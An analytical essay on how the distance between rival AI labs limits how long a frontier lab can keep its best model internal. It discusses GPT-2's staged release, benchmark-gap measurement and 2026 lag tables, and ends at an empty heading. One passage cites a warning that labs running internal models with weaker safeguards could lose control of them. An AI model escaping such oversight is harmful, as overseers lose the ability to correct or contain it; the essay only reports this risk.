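# How close rival labs are to the leader as a limit on withholding frontier AI

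## Why a nearby rival limits how long a lab can keep its best model to itself

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them. When a lab finishes a new model, it can sell access at once or hold the model back, using it inside the company without offering it to the public. Competitors affect how long it can hold a model back, because a rival that sells something equally good can take its customers. The leader is the company with the most capable model at a given time, released or not, and its lead is how far ahead it is of the next company, usually measured in months.

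### From training to release

Training a model takes weeks or months of computation, which adjusts billions of numerical values called parameters or weights. The lab's own staff normally get the finished model first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. During this period, staff test the model and also use it for tasks such as writing code or preparing training data. The lab may then release the model to selected partners only. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and organisations in this way, according to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, in the newsletter Understanding AI. In a general release, any paying customer can use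 the model.

Holding time is the time from a model's first internal deployment to its general release, and it is rarely zero. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before public release. Stix and colleagues put GPT-4's holding time at six months. Labs would spend some of this time on ordinary testing even without competitors, but competition may limit how much longer they can wait.

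Most frontier labs sell closed models, which customers can reach only through a service run by the developer or a partner, so the developer can monitor use and cut off access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

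Labs have several reasons to delay releasing their best models. If a model can write convincing propaganda or find flaws in software, releasing it lets anyone with an account use it for those purposes. The model may also help the lab's researchers build its successor, and selling access would give competitors the same help. Releases also reveal information. Understanding AI notes that competitors copied the key insights of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, within months. Some competitors also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Release tension* (2026), an article in The Economist, points out that the surest protection is to deny access to those who would distil. The article adds that computing power is scarce, so a lab that cannot serve everyone may prefer to admit customers as capacity allows. Restricted access also strengthens labs against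 companies that build applications on their models, since those companies struggle to support a model they cannot use.

The case for release is mostly financial. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that labs recoup a significant fraction of their training costs in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay cuts into that short period. Ball added that investment in data centres assumes a roughly worldwide market, which a lab cannot serve by selling to a hundred approved companies. He was writing about delays caused by the US government, but a voluntary delay would cost a lab just as much.

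### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced an early version of this choice in February 2019, after it trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not publish the full model because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. This was unusual, because researchers in the field routinely released their models.

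OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Between releases, the company looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside research partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, uses GPT-2 as its example of staged release. It also observes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so a lab may need more time than its competitors leave it.

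OpenAI knew that the delay would be temporary. In its February announcement, it conceded that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on interviews with AI researchers, staff had seen a Google blog post in January 2019 that mentioned generating "realistic, long articles" as an application. They concluded that others were about to reach the same capability and would release it in the normal way. When OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, it listed the likelihood and timing of replication by others as one of the factors.

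Other groups soon reproduced GPT-2, but most did not publish their versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of these groups and knew of no public release at full size. Some held back deliberately. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news articles, and did not offer its largest versions for general download. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a replica but decided against it after talking to researchers.

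In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy of OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the original. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling. A Google programme supplied the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. The copy was easier to build because they could adapt the code of Grover, whose developers had withheld their largest models but published their training code.

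When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, larger models from other developers were already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release schedule to give the field a complete test case. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success because about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the largest GPT-2.

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and had no customers to lose, so it did not face the commercial pressure that today's labs do. Other developers' progress still mattered, because withholding a model does little to prevent misuse once an equal one is available elsewhere. Training costs have since risen. Students could borrow $50,000 worth of computing then, whereas Delaney and Acharya put frontier training runs in 2025 at close to $1 billion. Far fewer organisations can now reproduce a leader's work, but most of those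 that can are companies with a reason to sell the result.

### The argument in four premises

The commercial version of the argument has four premises:

1. A rival will reach the leader's level within some months.
2. The rival will sell what it builds.
3. Customers will then move to the rival.
4. The leader cannot afford to lose them.

The conclusion is that the leader can hold a model back for about as long as its lead lasts.

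Some simple arithmetic makes this more exact. Call the time from the leader's first internal deployment of a model to a rival's general release of a comparable one the exclusive window. The holding time uses up the first part of it. The rest is the public gap, the time from the leader's general release of a level of capability to the rival's:

exclusive window = holding time + public gap

Suppose a rival will start selling a comparable model eight months after the leader's staff begin using theirs. If the leader withholds its model for two months, it will be the only seller for six. If it waits all eight, it will have no time as the only seller, and if it waits longer, the product it sells will be weaker than the rival's. Eight months is therefore the upper limit in this example, and a lab that needs the income Ball describes would have reason to release much sooner.

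A rival can catch up only if it has enough computing power and either learns the leader's methods or finds its own. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovations would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and it doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. The leader also has to be able to predict roughly when a rival will catch up. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) describes a market in which leaders rise and fall every few months, but a lab deciding whether to wait another month has to guess at models that its competitors have not yet shown anyone.

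A rival that has caught up may still not sell its model, because it may have the same motives for secrecy as the leader or too few chips to serve the public. Governments can also intervene. Axios warned in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the US government might limit how fast US labs release models while Chinese competitors faced no such limit. Still, one capable company that is free and willing to sell is enough to limit how long the leader can withhold its model. In 2019 several groups kept their copies of GPT-2 private, but the two students at Brown who released theirs were enough to end the delay. An open-weight release would have much the same effect today, because other companies could run the model and sell access to it.

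Customers cannot use the leader's withheld model, so they compare the rival's new model with the models the leader sells. They will switch only if the difference matters for their work and outweighs the trouble of switching. Some products reduce that trouble. *Release tension* gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that lets businesses change the underlying model without retraining their staff, whereas a lab's own coding tool ties them to that lab. The leader can also improve what it sells without releasing its best model. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, suggests that labs could keep refining and distilling their public models, making them better and cheaper, while keeping the largest new model internal.

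Losing customers would hurt a leading lab that depends on AI sales and has promised its investors rapid growth more than one with a large profitable business elsewhere. The premise that losing customers hurts would fail if a model became worth more inside the lab than on the market. Stix and colleagues expect that revenue from selling access "may quickly pale" beside the gains from using highly advanced systems internally, above all to automate AI research.

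### Who thinks the limit is tight or loose, and why it matters

Commentators tend to assert only parts of this argument. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that labs had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging", which supports the premise that rivals catch up. Ball's account of training costs supports the premise that leaders need the sales. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* raised a similar objection, asking how labs could keep their revenue growing exponentially if they stopped releasing their best models.

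Anthropic's written policy also ties withholding a model to being ahead of rivals, though for safety rather than commercial reasons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under an appendix described by the newsletter Understanding AI, if no other company had released a model with "significant capabilities", Anthropic would delay releasing its own until it had a strong argument for deployment or had lost the lead. According to the newsletter, Anthropic was reportedly keeping its large Opus models for internal use in 2024 while selling the smaller Sonnet ones. It later resumed releasing Opus, perhaps to compete with OpenAI's o3. If so, a rival's product shortened the time Anthropic kept Opus to itself, but the company has not confirmed its motive.

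Others expect the limit to loosen. Delaney and Acharya argue that the incentive to keep a model internal grows as models get better at research and engineering, so the gap between internal and public systems could widen and some important systems might never be released. Stix and colleagues likewise think companies may scale back outside sales to stay ahead. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and gives a chance of perhaps 10% that the mid-2026 generation will be the last that nearly anyone can buy. It also considers it more likely than not that labs will never widely deploy superhuman AI researchers until they have achieved superintelligence.

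When the limit is tight, the public sees nearly the best systems soon after they are built. Independent researchers can test them, and legislators can judge the state of the technology from products on sale. People who worry mainly about misuse may find this alarming, since dangerous abilities would spread just as fast. Delaney and Acharya describe the period before release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. If a rival were four months behind, competition would limit this period to about four months.

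If rivals were far behind, a lab could withhold its best model for longer. This would give defenders more time, but it would also let a large gap develop, out of public view, between the lab's internal and public models. Stix and colleagues warn that a lab might run its strongest systems with weaker safeguards than its public ones, and could lose control of them or gather economic and political power without outsiders noticing. How long a lab can withhold a model also matters to people who consider such risks remote, because it determines whether other businesses and scientists can buy the best tools or must work with older ones.

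## How a difference between models is turned into months

Of the two parts of the exclusive window, outsiders can measure only the public gap with any confidence. Labs seldom announce when their staff began using a model. Release dates are public, however, and so are many scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models. Analysts combine the two in three steps:

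1. Take the follower's model and note its score and its release date.
2. Find the earliest date on which a leading model had the same score or a higher one.
3. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that is the gap. The chart includes only the 23 models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model, because the others don't show how fast the best open-weight models are improving. The same method can be used to compare two companies, with one as the leader and the other as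 the follower.

The result is called the horizontal gap because, on a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, it is the length of a horizontal line from the follower's model back to the leaders' curve. The vertical gap is the difference in points on a single day. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which made the vertical gap nine points. The horizontal gap measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current score. It doesn't show how long the follower will need to gain the other nine points. If the leader has just made a large jump, a follower can be many points behind even though its horizontal gap is short.

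Some analysts instead divide the gap in scores between models by the rate at which the frontier, the best score so far, is rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives 0.36 of a year, or a little over four months. The 95% confidence interval for the rate was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which gives a range of 3.6 to 5.3 months. The paper concluded that the leading labs were easily within a year of each other and probably within a few months.

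### One scale from many benchmarks

Both calculations need a score that means the same thing for old and new models. No single benchmark provides this, because most go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on work by Ho and colleagues. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

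The ECI uses one formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of only 0.08, the same two models should score 49% and 59%, so ARC-AGI separates models near that difficulty more sharply.

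A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores, without using any information about a model's release date, developer or computing power. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

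Scores have meaning only relative to one another. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a difference of 20 points is the gap between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still held, a model with an eight-point lead could complete tasks about three times as long.

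Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A business that buys AI for programming may therefore see a different gap from the one on the general scale.

For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, has a score of 157.33 in the data Epoch AI published in September 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, falls just short of that at 156.22. The first frontier model with a higher score is GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, released on 5 March. The horizontal gap is the time between that date and Kimi K3's release, which is 133 days. The vertical gap is 5.15 points, because the frontier stood at 162.48 on 16 July. At the recent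 pace of 14 points a year given by Epoch AI, that converts to 134 days.

The close agreement is partly luck. Frontier scores rise in steps, so a small change in the follower's score can move the matching date by weeks. With 1.3 more points, Kimi K3 would have matched a model from 23 April, and its gap would have been 84 days. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, which gives a gap of 217 days at the bottom and 84 at the top. A gap of "4.4 months" for one model could therefore easily be three months or seven, even before allowing for uncertainty in the closed models' scores.

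### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models appear to conflict. Besides the four-month average lag, it reported an average score gap of 8 points from January to late May 2026. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points should take 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculates the whole index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it is behind in all the others.

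This rule can shorten a gap by months. Suppose the closed frontier scores 150 from August and 153 from November, and an open-weight model scoring 149 appears the following March. By a strict comparison, the frontier passed 149 in August, so the gap is seven months. If the difference between 149 and 150 is too small to count, the frontier was not significantly better until November, and the gap is four months. Epoch AI reports that its average gap would rise from four months to six if it required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. That would bring the average close to the figure of 6.4 months.

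A faster frontier explains less. On the scores published with the four-month estimate, the frontier rose 5.2 points in the 133 days between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 14 points a year, which is no faster than usual. Epoch AI's September scores put the same rise at 6.6 points, or 18 a year, and at that speed 8 points would take 5.3 months. The models had not changed between May and September, but Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, and a pace measured over a few months is sensitive to these revisions.

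Averaging does not explain the low figure either, because Epoch AI's method makes the average longer than the typical gap on release day. It counts every day, including the weeks between open-weight releases when the best available model is getting older. The remaining difference between six and 6.4 months is small enough to come from rounding and from comparing a smooth trend with a frontier that moves in steps.

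For judging how long a leader can wait, the six-month figure is the better estimate of how far behind the followers were. The four-month figure is closer to the earliest point a cautious leader should expect a plausible match. Its drawback is that a follower with few or inconsistent benchmark results is more likely to count as level with the leader, because its range of possible scores is wider.

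The same lead in points can also represent different amounts of time in different periods. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 a year among reasoning models. An 8-point lead equals 16 months at the slower pace and about seven at the faster one. Counting the months between the frontier reaching a score and a rival matching it avoids this problem, because it uses actual dates instead of an average pace.

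### Lag at release and lag today

The other widely used scale is the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which is meant for comparing current models and changes often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026 alone, many with new tests or new weights, so a score from January cannot be compared with one from November. Applying one version to every model solves that problem but can make the ranking of older models unreliable. When yaroslavvb scored models back to 2023 on tests chosen for 2026, the oldest ones were bunched near the bottom in an unreliable order, and the small model Solar Mini had to be removed because it ranked above clearly stronger ones.

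Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Progress Index in October to track models over time on one continuous scale. Like the ECI, the index uses item response theory (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*), but it draws on the company's own evaluations. Many models have adjustable effort settings, and the index shows each model at its highest-scoring setting.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to measure how far the main open-weight releases since May 2024 lagged behind closed models. For each release, it counts the days between the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September. On 3 December, when Raschka made his calculation,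 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

Both numbers are correct. The 64 days are the lag at release, which is the public gap for that level of capability and was fixed once the weights were out. The 93 days are the lag today, which is the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. It would have grown by the same 29 days if the closed labs had released nothing in the meantime.

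A leader that wants to know how long it will be the only seller of a new model should look at lags at release. The lag today is more useful to a customer choosing between products on sale, or to someone asking how old the best freely downloadable model is. Mixing the two measures produces false trends. An analyst who measured the lag on 4 November and again on 3 December might report that open-weight models had fallen a month further behind, even though the extra month might reflect only the passage of time.

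By 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by 31 points and 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 14 points and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days behind the frontier. One point therefore corresponded to 3 days in the upper part of this range and 6 days in the lower part.

The gap also depends on which release date is used. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before its weights came out. If Moonshot was selling access by then, the public gap was at most 56 days for customers who only wanted to use the model, and 64 for those who wanted to run it themselves. Competition for the leader's customers begins when access goes on sale.

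The choice of scale can matter much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was 2.2 months behind on yaroslavvb's chart, where it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February. On Epoch AI's September ECI scores it has 149.24, a level the frontier passed with GPT-5 in August 2025, which makes the gap 8.5 months. The same change of scale moves GLM-5.2 from 3.4 months behind to 6.9. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in Raschka's calculation and 133 on the ECI. All three look further behind on the ECI, so readers could easily mistake a change of scale between two estimates for a change in the gap itself.

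Trends also depend on the scale. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust the result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's calculation gives a lag of 93 days on the predicted date.

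### Errors and their direction

Most of the known errors make the follower look closer than it is. One is training aimed at public benchmarks. A developer that knows the questions, or the type of question, can raise a model's score without improving its other work as much. This narrows the measured gap only if followers do it more than leaders, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026 so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the difference between the best open-weight and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. The company also replaced and reweighted several tests at the same time, so privacy may account for only part of the change.

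Developers also choose which results to publish, and favour good ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. Selective reporting favours whichever side does more of it, so it can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Saturated tests, on which the best models already score close to 100%, also shrink the apparent lead. With ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, the ECI formula gives a model at 165 an expected score of 98.4% and a model at 170 an expected score of 99.4%. That five-point gap in ECI changes the expected score by one percentage point, compared with 24 percentage points between 145 and 150, so a few ambiguous questions could hide the difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object for this reason in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* to measuring all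 of AI history with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its time. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it rates a model, so some of the evidence comes from tests that can still distinguish between models.

A follower can also match a leader's score without being as useful. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, according to Raschka, but Cloutier and colleagues maintain that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If they are right, the 130 days understated how long the leaders had before customers could switch to an open-weight model. Occasionally, a score gap overstates the leader's advantage instead. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable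 in its own field, and such a model could take customers from a leader that seemed to be far ahead.

Averaging only the leads that rivals have closed can understate how long leads last, because it leaves out those still open. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI frontier at 162.48 on 9 June 2026, and no other company's model had matched that score when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September. Such an average would leave out Anthropic's lead at that level, which had already lasted 84 days. Suppose followers closed three leads after two, three and four months, while a fourth remains open after seven. The closed leads average three months, but the average for all four will be at least four months, because the open lead will last at least seven.

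Leaving out leads that rivals haven't yet closed makes the typical lead look too short. The error is worst when a leader is pulling away, because the longest leads are the ones still open. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts those patients as having lived at least that long, and the method works equally well for leads.

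The charts include only models that outsiders can test, so a leader that withholds its best model looks closer to its rivals than it is. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. Epoch's September list of frontier models goes from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June and omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected partners in April.

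The size of this error depends on how long each side holds its models:

lag between internal systems = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If two models were released 64 days apart, and the leader had used its model internally for 60 days before release and the follower for 20, the internal gap between the labs would be 104 days. The exclusive window would be 124 days, because the follower's internal use does not shorten it. If both labs had held their models for the same length of time, the public gap would equal the internal gap.

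## How far apart the leading closed labs are

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the highest public ECI score at some point since the start of 2025, while xAI and Meta have followed some months behind. The table gives the lag at release for the main models of 2026, counted from the first day any lab sold a model with at least the same score. The scores come from data Epoch AI published in September 2026, except Gemini 4 Argon's, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

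| Lab | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 1.8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 2.8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | none |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 154.6 | 2.3 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 5.3 months |
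| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 166 | 1.4 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 February | 152.1 | 3.0 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 152.6 | 4.6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 5.9 months |

Anthropic trailed OpenAI by two or three months until June, when it took the lead. The other three labs all improved their scores between the spring and August, but the frontier rose faster, and by August they were five or six months behind.

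Google's August figure of 5.3 months was a poor guide to its next release. All the closed models Google had added to the ECI list since February came from its Flash line, which is smaller and cheaper than its Pro line, so the figure reflected what Google had chosen to sell as much as what it could build. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored nine points higher than the Flash model of early September and matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released 42 days earlier.

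Meta's figure of 5.9 months is fragile for a different reason. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.16, just above GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, Meta's lag would have been 7.8 months.

### How long public leads last

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch AI, counted 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with models staying there for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

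Those seven weeks understate how long a company keeps its lead, because the count includes models replaced by their own developer, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro. The company in first place on the ECI changed four times in 2025 and three times in 2026 up to early December. Google led for 16 days from 31 March 2025 and for 23 days from 18 November. OpenAI led for the seven months in between and for another six from December. Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, OpenAI retook it with GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic regained it with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

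A leader that keeps releasing better models can stay on top for months while rivals catch up with each of its older ones. The time rivals took to match each earlier model's score is therefore more useful to a lab deciding how long to hold back a single model. The next table gives this time for every model that set an ECI record from o1 to Claude Fable 5, counting only matches by the five labs.

| Record-setting model | Released | Days until a second lab matched it | Days until a third lab did |
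|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 104 (Google) | 156 (Anthropic) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 (OpenAI) | 100 (xAI) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 (Google) | 222 (Anthropic) |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 161 (Google) | 167 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 103 (Google) | 182 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 (Google) | 121 (Anthropic) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 (OpenAI) | 79 (Anthropic) |
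| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 (Anthropic) | 237 (Meta) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 112 (Anthropic) | 189 (Google) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 96 (Anthropic) | 180 to 222 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 47 (Anthropic) | 131 to 173 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | about 86 (OpenAI) | 86 to 126 |

No third lab had matched the scores in the last three rows when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, but Gemini 4 Argon exceeded all of them on 13 October, so those rows give ranges.

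The median time until a second lab caught up was about 100 days. The twelve cases are not independent, since they come from only eight rival releases. Gemini 3 Pro overtook four OpenAI models on the same day.

Some of the longer gaps also depend on score differences too small to matter to a customer. Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, but o3's lead lasted 216 days. Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points after 56 days, and Anthropic took another 70 days to pass it. Treating models within 0.2 points of each other as equal reduces the median gap from 100 days to 85.

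Which lab leads can depend on when the scores were calculated. The scores that Epoch AI published with its study of GPT-4's lead put Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29. On those scores, Anthropic did not take the lead in June. By September, Fable 5 was ahead, with 162.48 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71.

Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an agentic era that began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. The latest rate amounts to about two releases every 100 days. If the two companies release equally often, one that withheld a model for 100 days could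 expect about one release from its rival.

### Two indices, two leaders

In September 2026 the two main indices ranked the leading labs differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On the Intelligence Index it scored 61, five points below Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In August, Meta had been about six months behind on the ECI.

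Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. That figure accounts for uncertainty in the ECI scores but not for the choice of benchmarks, and the Intelligence Index's different choice was enough to reverse the order.

The Intelligence Index changed the day after Astra's results appeared. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning on which the best models had come to score about the same, and added two tests built around long documents and office projects. By November, the same GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 instead of 61. Other evaluators have similar trouble. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

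### Leads in one field

A general index combines strengths and weaknesses into one number, so they can cancel out. Suppose one lab is three points ahead in mathematics and its rival is three points ahead in programming. If the index gives both fields equal weight, the labs look level.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI led overall but trailed Anthropic in software engineering, the field where Anthropic earned much of its revenue. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate versions of the ECI for individual fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If software scores rise at the general pace of 14 points a year, the three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress.

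Artificial Analysis found the same order on a separate index for coding agents, models that write and test software inside a tool such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Fable 5.1 led with 70, and Astra scored 67, about the same as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5, which could matter more to some buyers than a three-point difference in score.

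By November Anthropic led the general ranking, but OpenAI still had the better model in some areas. Its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 1318 points to 1271 at building interactive 3D scenes and by 79 to 75 on a preview test for robotics, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Even separate scores for each field don't measure the product around the model. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they judged that it did not give users a better experience. They attribute this to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, which Anthropic had spent longer refining. OpenAI led the ECI throughout the spring of 2026, but Axios reported that Anthropic had by then overtaken it in revenue from businesses.

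*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a limited number of fields, such as chip design, finance, law and software engineering. Its benchmark covers eleven of these fields, and the best model scored 12%. If the paper is right about the revenue, a leading lab should estimate its lead separately for each field that its revenue comes from. A lab with a five-month general lead might have a much shorter lead in the field that brings in most of its income.

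### What the labs say about themselves

Labs have an incentive to appear ahead of their rivals, and their announcements often claim more than independent tests support. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and described it as the best model to date for software engineering. The ECI supported the claim about general capability, but both independent coding measures put Fable 5.1 ahead.

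### The distance to the second lab and to the third

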